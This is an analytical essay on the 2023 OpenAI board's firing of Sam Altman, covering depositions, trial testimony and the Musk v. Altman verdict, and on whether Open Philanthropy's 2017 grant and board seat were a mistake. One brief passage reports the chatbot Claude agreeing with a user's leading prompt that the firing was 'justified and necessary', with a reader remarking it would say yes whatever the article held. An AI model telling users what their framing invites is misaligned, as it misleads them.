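In October 2023 Toner, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels published *Decoding Intentions*, about how governments and companies can make their intentions credible by making sacrifices. It compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, which it praised for delaying the release of its chatbot, Claude, and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have spurred. Altman reprimanded Toner and told colleagues in an email that the paper was dangerous at a time when the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. OpenAI's senior leaders, including Sutskever, then discussed whether she should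 leave the board. Toner defended the paper as academic work, though she told the board she wished she had phrased parts of it better.

Mowshowitz thought that the paper was unimportant, that hardly anyone had read it, and that Altman was using it as a pretext to remove Toner. He believed Altman would then have reshaped the rest of the board, so the directors had to either fire him while they had Sutskever's vote or let him finish taking control. Mowshowitz called the attempt to remove Toner "a smoking gun", but admitted that he could see why the directors did not expect others to agree.

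Sutskever's deposition weakens that claim. He testified that he had found it strange for Toner to write the article and thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. A few weeks before his vote made Altman's firing possible, he had discussed Toner's departure with Altman and at one point supported it. Many ordinary boards would also object to a director who publicly praised a competitor's safety record at their own company's expense. As a director himself, Altman was entitled to argue that a colleague should go.

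Altman was not entitled to lie to the board, and the serious allegation is that he misrepresented McCauley's view of Toner to Sutskever. By 2025 Mowshowitz was relying mainly on this allegation. He argued that a board should fire a chief executive who lies to directors about one another to gain control of it, almost regardless of what else is true. Someone familiar with Altman's side of the story told a reporter that Altman admitted being "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but denied trying to manipulate anyone. He may have made an innocent mistake, since people sometimes take a colleague's politeness for agreement. But several directors compared notes and thought he had misrepresented them, which makes that less likely.

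According to people familiar with the board's discussions, the incident was one of several examples that convinced the directors they couldn't trust Altman, but it did not prompt their decision to fire him.

The deposition also makes it hard to argue that Altman started the fight. Altman may have been manoeuvring for control of the board in October 2023, but Sutskever said he had been considering removing him for at least a year, since well before the paper came out. He had not acted because it wasn't feasible until enough directors had left that the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

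### Gwern's reconstruction

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer well known among rationalists, pieced together a more detailed version in a series of LessWrong comments that ran from the week of the firing into 2024. In this account, Altman's side and the outside directors were too evenly split to agree on new appointments, so the board shrank as people left. Altman believed he had Sutskever's vote. With Toner removed, he could have appointed directors of his choice and gained a permanent majority. But he had misjudged Sutskever, and the directors used their brief majority to fire Altman without warning.

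Gwern also tried to explain why directors who had supposedly watched Altman mislead people for years took so long to act. Altman had voluntarily helped create the structure that allowed a nonprofit board to fire him, which was good evidence of his sincerity. Gwern thought Altman had been sincere then, and that after OpenAI's success he came to believe just as sincerely that the mission needed him in total control. In Gwern's account, the directors were slow to notice the change because Altman's record gave them good reason to trust him, and once they noticed, they had to move fast.

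This theory about Altman's state of mind is more charitable to everyone involved than most accounts. It explains a puzzle that Mowshowitz's version leaves open, but it would be very hard to test.

Gwern was probably wrong about what turned Sutskever against Altman. Gwern first dated the change to 15 November, two days before the firing, when executives discussed distancing OpenAI from EA on a Slack channel that included Sutskever. In December the Wall Street Journal reported that in early October Sutskever had recommended firing Altman and had cited about 20 examples of Altman misleading executives. Gwern then accepted that the Slack discussion might not have been so important. Sutskever's testimony that he had waited a year puts the change even earlier.

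Gwern's broader account has held up better. Sutskever testified that he sent his memo only to the outside directors because, if Altman had learned of their discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever, who had worked closely with Altman for years, feared the sort of manoeuvre that Gwern described.

According to press reports from the following weeks, which Gwern also collected, several senior leaders had complained to the board that Altman pitted employees against each other and created "pockets of chaos". Some employees reportedly feared retaliation. McCauley had reportedly been trying to talk to executives without Altman present, and Altman had demanded to know about any contact between the board and his staff. Much of this came from anonymous people familiar with the board's thinking, so in 2023 it was mostly one side's story. People making the same complaints,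 possibly including some of these sources, have since testified under oath, which is a good reason to take the early reports more seriously.

### The WilmerHale review

The WilmerHale review gave the first formal judgement in March 2024. According to the published summary, it found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" when they fired Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond to their concerns.

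Both sides can quote the summary of WilmerHale's findings. WilmerHale found that the directors were allowed to fire Altman but not obliged to, which fits equally poorly with claims that they abused their power and claims that his conduct left them no choice. It did not say whether firing him was wise, which is what effective altruists were mostly arguing about.

Gwern had predicted that the review would clear Altman, and dismissed it as a whitewash from the beginning. The lawyers had looked only at the events around the firing, and had apparently not promised witnesses confidentiality. They cited 30,000 documents and dozens of interviews, which Gwern thought was little for more than three months' work. Gwern also thought "did not mandate removal" was faint praise for a chief executive, and complained that headlines were kinder to Altman than that wording justified.

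The criticism of the review's narrow scope is fair, and outsiders can't check how the firm reached its conclusions because OpenAI published only a summary. But "whitewash" seems too strong, since a firm determined to vindicate Altman would hardly have volunteered that the board was within its rights. Sutskever testified that the lawyers had interviewed him and that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, though he was too far removed from it to judge its integrity.

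### Sutskever's memo under questioning

Sutskever's memo is the closest available record of the case against Altman that the directors saw. His deposition is unusually good evidence about the memo, because he was under oath and lawyers for both Musk and OpenAI questioned him. Questioning by Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed how damning the memo was, while OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, established that Sutskever had checked little of it.

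D'Angelo was most likely the director who asked Sutskever for screenshots. On the memo's first page, Sutskever accused Altman of lying, "undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another". He thought Altman should be fired. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak, and sent a separate memo criticising Brockman. He told Molo he had been "pretty careful" about what he included.

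Under Eddy's questioning, that care looked rather limited. Most or all of the screenshots and many of the stories came from Murati. Sutskever had written that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. He based this on Murati's account of a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, and did not ask Lightcap about it. He had also written, again on Murati's word, that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. He did not ask Brockman and, when asked why not, said, "It didn't occur to me."

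One of the most serious allegations was that Altman had told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need review by the joint safety board, when the head lawyer, Jason Kwon, had said no such thing. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said that he had thought he knew at the time, but that his knowledge was second-hand.

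In the memo he had suggested that the directors talk to other people, including the senior researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had followed this up, and did not recall discussing it with the other directors. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", and called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

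These admissions weaken the memo but don't discredit it. Sutskever told Eddy that he had since learned nothing that changed his view of the safety-board episode. The screenshots were real messages, even if they all came from one person. Sutskever also had first-hand knowledge of at least one important example. He testified that Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the Journal's reporting, Altman had promised each of them that he could direct OpenAI's research, and as a result the company lost months of productivity and Sutskever began looking for a way to replace Altman.

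Some of the complaints weren't about honesty. One was that Altman had failed to take a firm position when Dario Amodei, then still at OpenAI, wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought Altman should have rejected those conditions outright. Such indecision is a reasonable criticism of a manager, but it does little to support an accusation of lying.

Mowshowitz argued in March 2025 that the board had a fiduciary duty to fire Altman, or its members were "outright lying about what happened", or both. The deposition, about six months later, shows that he overlooked a third possibility. The directors could have been telling the truth about what they believed, and could have had good reason to distrust Altman, even though some of the stories they relied on were incomplete or wrong. Mowshowitz also pasted the Journal's article into the chatbot Claude, which agreed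 that the firing was "justified and necessary" if the reporting was accurate. This adds little to his case for the same reason, and one of his readers remarked that a prompt like that would get a yes whatever was in the article.

The directors also had evidence that did not come through Sutskever or Murati, such as the discrepancy over the GPT-4 enhancements and the unannounced release of ChatGPT. The Journal reported that Altman had let Microsoft test a version of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and had not told the directors about the breach. Because the board had learned all this from its own dealings with Altman, it could reasonably find the evidence from Sutskever and Murati easier to believe, though it should still have checked that evidence.

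### What the witnesses said at the trial

Murati's sworn testimony in the trial of Musk's lawsuit filled one of the gaps that Eddy had exposed, which was that Sutskever had taken her stories on trust. According to Khaleej Times, she testified that she had been concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he had been creating chaos, had undermined her as technology chief, and had at times been deceptive with her and others. The general complaint therefore no longer rests on Sutskever's account of what she told him, although her testimony doesn't verify every item in the memo.

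Shivon Zilis, a former director, supported the complaint about ChatGPT. She testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that the product was released without any communication with directors, and that she had raised concerns about Altman internally a couple of times. She was not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but her account of the release matches Toner's.

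Toner and McCauley both gave evidence about the decision. Toner described a pattern of behaviour that included Altman's lack of candour and his "resistance of board oversight", according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). The claim about oversight matters for the defence. A board can often leave alone an executive who is merely difficult with colleagues, but directors can't do their job if he also resists their attempts to find out what is going on.

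Sutskever testified that behaviour like Altman's did not help a company reach any big goal, safe AGI among them, according to Republic World's *OpenAI showdown* (2026). Sutskever had a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026), and he had said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. If anything, those interests gave him reason to soften his criticism of the company's chief executive, but he now runs a rival AI company and had his own part in the crisis to justify.

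Altman denied the accusation. When Molo asked him in court whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (CBS News, 2026) reports that he hesitated first. *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that when Molo put the directors' and executives' accusations to him, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of it. He called the firing an "incredible betrayal". A witness in his position would be expected to make a general denial whether guilty or innocent, so explaining the particular episodes, such as what he had told Sutskever about McCauley, would have helped him more.

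Sutskever told the court that he signed the staff's letter to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. That explains his public regret, which, along with the signature, looked at first like a retraction of his accusation against Altman. He was still making the accusation under oath two and a half years later. He seems to have decided that OpenAI with Altman was better than no OpenAI. That counts against the board's decision to hold out after the firing, but much less against its reasons for wanting Altman gone.

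Murati's position is harder for the defence to explain. She supplied more of the evidence than anyone, but she still wanted Altman to remain chief executive. Perhaps she mainly feared that the company would collapse. But she may have thought that Altman was deceptive and chaotic and still the right person for the job, a conclusion that many people who work for successful founders reach. The directors had a duty that she did not have, and could reasonably weigh the same facts differently. Even so, her support for him makes it awkward to argue that his conduct obviously required his removal.

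Taken together, the evidence makes it likely that Altman misled colleagues and directors several times and resisted the board's supervision. It shows that the directors had reasonable grounds to fire him, but not that they had to, partly because they never properly investigated the allegations before acting on them.

### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

On 18 May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, dismissed the case. The outcome therefore does not vindicate Altman.

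Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had committed a "breach of charitable trust" by abandoning OpenAI's founding mission and had then profited from it, with Microsoft's help. A nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to agree unanimously that he had missed the deadline for suing set by the statute of limitations, though the final decision belonged to the judge. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) says the jurors "sidestepped" the questions at the heart of the case. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that the verdict form shows they answered only questions about the deadline.

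The jury also never reached the claim against Microsoft, or OpenAI's argument that Musk's own conduct should count against him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). When Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, she meant the finding about timing.

The verdict concerned a period well before the firing. The deadlines for the three counts fell in August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and the jury decided that any harm to Musk came before them. The latest deadline, August 2022, was 15 months before the board fired Altman.

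The firing came up at the trial because a magistrate judge had ruled it relevant and Musk's lawyers used it to attack Altman's honesty. The jury did not have to decide whether Altman had lied to the directors or whether they were right to remove him. A victory for Musk would not have settled whether the firing was right either, because his complaint was about turning a charity into a business, which was not why the directors had fired Altman. The nonprofit whose board they sat on already controlled a for-profit company.

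Both sides overstated the result. OpenAI's lawyer said the verdict confirmed that the lawsuit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor, though the jury had made no finding about Musk's motives. Musk said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity", and that he would appeal. The trial's testimony is valuable for judging the board, but the verdict adds almost nothing.

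### Who changed their mind

In the first thread, Jonas Vollmer set up a prediction market on how people would see Altman's removal a year later. The idea was sensible, but a year was too short, because the Journal's detailed account, Sutskever's deposition and the trial all came after November 2024.

Few of the people who had argued in public about the board seem to have changed sides, though several changed their reasons. In the first week, JWS wrote that the reporting had changed but that "a lot of my intuitions and feelings haven't shifted much". Pablo's defence of the board that week relied partly on a comment by Gwern, who gave up a favourite theory about what triggered the firing but remained just as suspicious of Altman. In March 2024 Gwern predicted that Altman would stay as chief executive and probably rejoin the board, and that Sutskever and Murati would leave or lose influence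 by the end of the year. All of this happened. The predictions were impressive about who would win the struggle for power, but they aren't evidence about who deserved to win it.

Mowshowitz held to his conclusion throughout. In *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony* (2025), he took the deposition as confirmation that the firing had been about lying and management, and wrote that Sutskever and Murati had moved against Altman "for very good reasons". But his account of how the fight began had changed. In 2023 he wrote that Altman started it by trying to remove Toner from the board. In 2025 he wrote that Sutskever and Murati started it, and treated the attempt to remove Toner as an additional cause. He gave less attention to how much of the memo was second-hand. He reported that Toner disputed Sutskever's account of the brief talks about merging with Anthropic, and found her highly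 credible on this, which ought to have made him a little more careful about Sutskever's memory elsewhere.

Others who read the deposition in 2025 were struck mainly by the accusation of dishonesty. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster with long-standing ties to EA, found it troubling that a man directing so much spending on AI should have "a huge lying problem". Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, replied to such criticism that Altman was "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most". Achiam worked for Altman but had recently criticised some of OpenAI's legal tactics in public, so he wasn't simply repeating the company's line. One of Mowshowitz's readers thought the affair now looked like an ordinary quarrel between co-founders, unusual mainly because the side that lost at first got its way within a week.

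Mowshowitz defends the board, but he considers Altman "well 'above replacement'" as head of OpenAI and would not want to exchange him for a generic executive. Sutskever similarly said in his deposition that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will probably be very good at power, so choosing one will be "a lot like choosing between different politicians". If they are right, Altman's dishonesty was a good reason to want somebody else, but firing him would only have served the mission if the directors had somebody better who could keep the job. Mowshowitz thinks they did, and that Murati could have been running OpenAI if the board had been open about its reasons from the start.

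## Whether Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant and board seat were a mistake

Some effective altruists think the main mistake was Open Philanthropy's decision to support OpenAI, six years before the firing. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. If the grant was a bad idea from the start, the directors' conduct in November 2023 matters less, because they were trying to control a company that the movement should not have supported.

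Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the grant. They complained that the money sped up dangerous research, that Open Philanthropy's approval was worth more to OpenAI than the money, and that the board seat achieved too little. These complaints are in tension with each other. For instance, if OpenAI hardly needed the money, the grant can't have sped up its research by much.

### What Open Philanthropy paid for

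Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years to spend as it liked. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), serious analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

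Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It wanted to get close to one of the few organisations that were openly trying to build transformative AI and had the researchers to do it, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It expected that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing the risks. That forecast has held up very well, which counts against the criticism that the whole grant was naive.

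Open Philanthropy's view of OpenAI's leaders has held up less well. It described them as "highly value-aligned with us". It had earlier disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, because keeping some breakthroughs secure might prove safer. It was no longer aware of any clear disagreements, but said it would not be surprised if some appeared later.

OpenAI originally asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support and a partnership instead. Open Philanthropy could have funded only the safety research and left the rest of OpenAI's budget to other donors, an option the later debate mostly ignored. It would then have had less influence, but also less responsibility for what OpenAI became.

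The personal ties were unusually close. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were researchers at OpenAI and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this when it announced the grant. But it had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", at least two of whom worked at OpenAI, though it also consulted other AI labs and safety organisations. Disclosing the conflict of interest warned readers to discount Open Philanthropy's judgement but did not make that judgement more independent.

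The published reasoning also does not mention the possibility that supporting OpenAI would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Open Philanthropy may have considered this privately, since it admitted that explaining its full thinking about the size of the grant would be "prohibitively difficult". But it believed that AI risk would matter most if transformative AI came early, so it had a particular reason to count faster development as a harm.

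### Ben Hoffman and the price of endorsement

Soon after the announcement, Ben Hoffman, a rationalist blogger, objected that Open Philanthropy was giving OpenAI more than money in return for the board seat. Some people thought Open Philanthropy had got the seat cheaply, since $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that backers had pledged to OpenAI. Hoffman argued that OpenAI would not give up a seat for a sum it hardly needed, so it had to be getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public backing.

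By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest group working on the problem, had received $500,000. Hoffman thought OpenAI's grant was just large enough to show the other safety groups their lower status, as part of a ritual of mutual validation. A commenter suggested instead that OpenAI had to compete for expensive machine learning researchers, while MIRI mostly wanted mathematicians. But Open Philanthropy said it was paying mainly for influence rather than research, so the cost of researchers would not explain the difference.

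Hoffman was probably wrong that the money meant little to OpenAI. Donors had pledged a billion dollars but had no obligation to pay it. Gwern estimated at the time that OpenAI cost about $9 million a year to run, so the grant could have paid for three years of work. A Wikipedia figure quoted in the later debate suggests that this estimate was too low but that the grant was still large. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses, which implies a total of about $32 million. The grant's $10 million a year would have covered almost a third of that.

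OpenAI could also have wanted Open Philanthropy's endorsement, and this part of Hoffman's objection lasted. Years later, after Altman had won the fight with the board, a LessWrong commenter argued that Open Philanthropy's cooperation had "bought moral legitimacy for OpenAI amongst EAs". The commenter said effective altruists might otherwise have denounced a company racing to build AGI, but many instead doubted it in private, said little in public, and went to work there. By this account, Altman courted the movement while OpenAI was small and discarded it once he no longer needed its approval. The commenter thought the grant was a major cause of this, though perhaps not sufficient alone.

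Others disliked the suggestion that Altman had schemed for years. One pointed out that he was only co-chair of the board in 2017 and became chief executive two years later. Another thought the story made him out to be uniquely Machiavellian. But the argument about legitimacy doesn't depend on anyone having planned it, because people who trust a funder will think better of a company it backs.

The grant's effect on recruitment could easily have outweighed the effect of the money. In an EA Forum discussion that began before the firing, one commenter called the grant quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made, measured by its counterfactual impact. The same commenter guessed that people with EA or similar motives who worked at OpenAI had sped up AI by six months to three years, far more than $30 million could have, but did not think the grant was the reason most of them were there.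 If the grant accounted for 5% of that effect, it would have brought advanced AI forward by between nine days and eight weeks. Both the speedup and the 5% are guesses, but they show that the endorsement could matter even if it explained little of the recruitment.

The commenter still thought the grant was worth it, arguing that making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment would easily justify making the race 0.001% faster, but conceded that the real speed-up was probably far larger. A sceptic replied that even a 0.1% speed-up might do enough harm to outweigh the benefit of the extra focus on alignment, but was so unsure that a decent argument could change their mind. Neither had any measurement of how much the grant had changed OpenAI's speed or its attention to safety.

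### From Karnofsky to Toner

Any benefits of the board seat would probably show in what Karnofsky did as a director. When somebody on the EA Forum asked how Open Philanthropy had used the seat, the most informed answer was that he had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. Copies of the thread show the author as anonymous, but the comment also appears on the user page of Moskovitz, who funded the grant. The commenter added that it is hard to show what difference any one director makes, and that he wasn't sure what he could legally share.

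Another commenter recalled someone saying that the seat had led to positive changes that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing. This may be true, but outsiders can't assess it. Karnofsky was on the board in 2019, when OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. He might deserve credit for that control or blame for the turn to investors, but nobody has published enough about the board's discussions to show which.

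Before the crisis, Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster AI progress was bad, all else equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he did not accept that OpenAI had been harmful overall, and he thought it took the risks more seriously than the company that would probably have existed in its place. The grant was partly meant to let Open Philanthropy take part in OpenAI's early decisions, which he considered separate from boosting the company. His overall verdict is garbled in the transcript that a forum commenter posted, but he does not seem to have counted the grant among Open Philanthropy's worse ones.

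In 2023, when OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to alignment research over four years, one commenter concluded that the grant had already proved worthwhile. Another replied that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, while the amount used for training was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, the amount would grow roughly 300-fold in four years, and 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.1% of the 2027 amount. It is also hard to credit Karnofsky with a promise that OpenAI made about two years after he left.

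Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* uses tax filings and archived copies of OpenAI's website to trace Karnofsky's departure from the board. Karnofsky resigned in autumn 2021, citing a potential conflict because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping her brother start Anthropic. The personal ties that Open Philanthropy had disclosed in 2017 now connected an OpenAI director to a competitor. OpenAI did not announce the resignation at the time, but removed his name from its website between October and November.

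Toner had joined on 8 September. Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had chosen her to take over his seat, because she had worked at Open Philanthropy and the seat seemed to be permanent. According to Wikipedia's article on Toner, a second-hand source, Karnofsky did invite her to replace him. The article also traces the founding of the Georgetown centre where she worked to a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, so she still had a connection to the funder after leaving its staff.

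When OpenAI announced Helen Toner's appointment to its board, it mentioned her earlier job at Open Philanthropy but did not present her as the funder's representative. Whatever part Karnofsky played in the appointment, OpenAI's leaders welcomed her publicly. Brockman praised her "deep thinking around the long-term risks and effects of AI", and Altman said he was "delighted to add her leadership to our board".

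The seat was probably not permanent. In its explanation of the grant, Open Philanthropy named Karnofsky as the new director and did not claim a right to choose his successor. Karnofsky told Patel that the seat was for "a few years". One of Loeber's readers commented that the deal had covered only three years, so Karnofsky could have nominated Toner but not imposed her, and she could not have passed the seat on. In March 2024, a commenter on the EA Forum wrote that, as they understood it, Open Philanthropy had not had a formal seat since Karnofsky left.

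None of these people produced a contract, but later events support them. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's executives thought they had to consult Open Philanthropy when they discussed removing Toner in October 2023. The grant therefore seems to have bought about four and a half years of Karnofsky on the board, and probably some say over his replacement. A LessWrong commenter who thought the original deal was reasonable blamed the safety side for not fighting harder to keep such a valuable seat, but by 2023 Open Philanthropy apparently had no seat of its own to keep.

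### What OpenAI would have done without the money

Moskovitz thought critics imagined that the grant had helped bring OpenAI into existence. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without it at "effectively 0%". After rereading messages from the time and talking to Karnofsky, he thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have raised investment and created its for-profit arm before 2019. Alternatively, its other donors might have given more.

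He was surely right about the 0%, since OpenAI was already more than a year old when the grant came. But as another commenter told him, many critics had in mind an OpenAI that survived with less money or on worse terms and progressed more slowly. The commenter wondered why OpenAI would give up something as valuable as a board seat if it could easily have found the money elsewhere.

Moskovitz answered that young companies routinely give seats to major investors. He recalled Altman's attitude as closer to "hey would you like to join in on this?" than to a plea for money. He was sceptical that the grant had sped things up, and hoped that taking part had slowed them down. He knows a lot about start-ups, but he had paid for the grant on the recommendation of an organisation he funds, and he judged it partly by asking the man who had taken the seat.

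Another commenter doubted that OpenAI's success was so assured. To attract an investor like Microsoft, which put in $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI may, in the commenter's view, have had to achieve something impressive before its money ran out. Cutting-edge research is unpredictable, and a team with more money can try again after an experiment fails. The commenter compared such research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough.

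The model is easy to calculate. Each draw fails with probability 0.99, so the chance of at least one breakthrough from *n* million dollars is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The value of the extra $30 million depends heavily on how much money OpenAI would have had without it:

| Other funding | Chance without the grant | Chance with the grant | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26% | 26 |
| $65 million | 48% | 62% | 13.5 |
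| $100 million | 63% | 73% | 9.5 |
| $970 million | 99.994% | 99.996% | 0.0015 |

The $30 million grant made almost no difference if OpenAI could count on its billion dollars, as the commenter who proposed the urn acknowledged, but it noticeably improved OpenAI's chances if only $100 million was certain.

Moskovitz called the urn a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI lab, and had watched it raise money several times without a great breakthrough, because investors liked the story and the smaller milestones. OpenAI would have needed to raise only another $30 million to keep going, at whatever valuation it could get, and it could in theory have drawn on the original pledges. Moskovitz is persuasive on this point. The urn has only one prize and does not allow for partial success, so it exaggerates how close OpenAI might have come to failing. But he did not really answer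 the point it illustrates, that money matters more to a research group the less it has.

OpenAI's spending roughly indicates which row is most realistic. At about $32 million a year, the three years of the grant would have cost about $95 million, and $65 million of that had to come from elsewhere. The true figure was probably higher because costs were rising, but the estimate is much closer to the $100 million case than to the $1 billion case.

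The amount OpenAI received does not settle the question, though, because its other donors might have given more if Open Philanthropy had refused. To decide between the cases, one would need to know how much of the pledged billion the donors had paid by 2019, how much more they would have paid if asked, and how much cash OpenAI had left when the investors' money arrived. If it still had $30 million, OpenAI could have afforded all its experiments up to then without the grant.

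The commenters knew only parts of this. In a separate LessWrong discussion, one doubted that Elon Musk, who left OpenAI's board in February 2018, would have given even $30 million in early 2017, when the founders had just realised they would need billions of dollars a year. Another replied that OpenAI would have turned to investors sooner.

If that is right, as Moskovitz also believed, the grant's main effect may have been to keep OpenAI a pure nonprofit for somewhat longer. That is much less than either side's rhetoric suggests, and it might even have been good if it gave Karnofsky more time to influence the company before investors arrived. But the grant's influence on who worked at OpenAI and what people thought of the company does not depend on any of these sums.

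### Stephen Fowler's argument

In 2024, a LessWrong user called Stephen Fowler argued against everyone responsible for the grant. His first premise was that it was increasingly clear OpenAI was failing to put safety ahead of making its systems more capable. His second was that this was the default outcome, because people and companies rarely turn down enormous profits and power. His third was that decision-makers have no "skin in the game" if terrible decisions have no repercussions.

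He concluded that anyone involved in recommending the grant "shouldn't be allowed anywhere near AI Safety decision making in the future". He named Karnofsky and Christiano, and said objective third parties might need to re-evaluate every major decision they had taken part in.

Few people who replied disputed the first premise. The objection to the second was that OpenAI had been a nonprofit in 2017, not a profit-seeking private company. Fowler's defenders answered that nonprofits can also accumulate wealth and power, and that OpenAI had found a way around its nonprofit status once that status became inconvenient. Fowler then clarified that he did not mean funders should never give money to fallible people. He meant they should be exceptionally cautious when a group's stated goal is to build AGI, because the rewards for breaking its promises will also be exceptional. This version of the premise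 is stronger, and Open Philanthropy does little to address it in its published reasoning.

The third premise is weaker than it sounds. One commenter noted that people who work on AI risk already think their own lives are at stake, along with everyone else's, and still make mistakes. Another doubted that the thought of organisations banding together to exclude him seven years later would have much influenced a grantmaker in 2017. Somebody replied that people do worry about how a decision will affect their long-term reputation. That seems right, but it is a better reason to criticise a bad decision than to exclude everyone involved.

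Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, replied that Open Philanthropy had made the grant for the partnership, not to make OpenAI go faster, so the grant was not shown to be bad just because OpenAI had turned out badly. A critic pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also said it expected general support to be beneficial in itself, which suggests that it wanted OpenAI to do more, unless it was just being polite to a grantee.

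Fowler objected that the seat seemed to have had little effect on governance, since the board had failed to remove Altman. He also said that the grant had let OpenAI "safety-wash" its products, by which he meant making them look safer than they were, and that the relationship had led people to work there and might have shortened the time until AGI. He had first complained that Open Philanthropy took the idea of open-sourcing AGI seriously, but withdrew this after rereading the passage.

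He also said that $30 million could have funded a group the size of MIRI for roughly a decade, paid for Super Bowl advertisements about AI safety for three to five years, or saved about 1,300 children's lives. That is about $23,000 a life, several times what charity evaluators in EA usually estimate, so he probably understated his case. But Open Philanthropy had other money, and it would not necessarily have spent the $30 million on any of these if it had turned OpenAI down.

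Shlegeris's main objection was that a decision can turn out badly without having been a mistake at the time. To justify losing faith in everyone involved, Fowler had to show that the grant was "extremely obviously ex ante bad", and Shlegeris didn't think Fowler had come close. After the board fired Altman, prediction markets gave a substantial chance that he would not return. If he hadn't, Fowler would hardly have called the seat's effect on governance underwhelming.

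This made Fowler slightly less confident, but he replied that Open Philanthropy had been close to OpenAI and knew far more than the average bettor. Shlegeris was right that the firing failed partly because of luck, so its failure can't show that the seat was worthless. But the odds in November 2023 show only how the fight looked once it had begun. They are weak evidence of what a careful funder should have expected in March 2017, when Karnofsky had no plan to remove anyone and hoped to influence colleagues he thought shared his values.

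A commenter proposed a more useful test of whether the bad outcome was obvious, which is whether anyone predicted it at the time. Hoffman objected in 2017 because he thought Open Philanthropy was selling its endorsement, not because he expected OpenAI to abandon safety for profit. Another commenter claimed to have argued publicly since 2018 that trying to influence AI companies from within would fail because of incentives and conflicts of interest. That is impressive foresight, but it came a year after the grant.

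The commenter who proposed the test also explained why it might understate how many people had doubts. As a newcomer in those years, the commenter would have assumed that respected, more experienced people had subtle reasons for making such a counterintuitive grant, and would not have argued. So the shortage of recorded objections is only weak evidence that the grant looked sensible. On the whole, Shlegeris had the better of this exchange, because Fowler gave good reasons to doubt the grant but did not show that it was indefensible, as his conclusion required.

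### Accountability and scapegoating

Even people who agreed that the grant was a mistake disagreed about what should happen to those responsible. One commenter thought Fowler was looking for scapegoats, and quoted Google's guidance on "blameless" post-mortems, which look for the causes of a failure without accusing anyone of bad behaviour. Aviation and medicine developed this practice because people hide mistakes when they expect punishment. Effective altruists would need help from the people involved to learn what had gone wrong at OpenAI, and those people were unlikely to provide it while others were calling for their removal.

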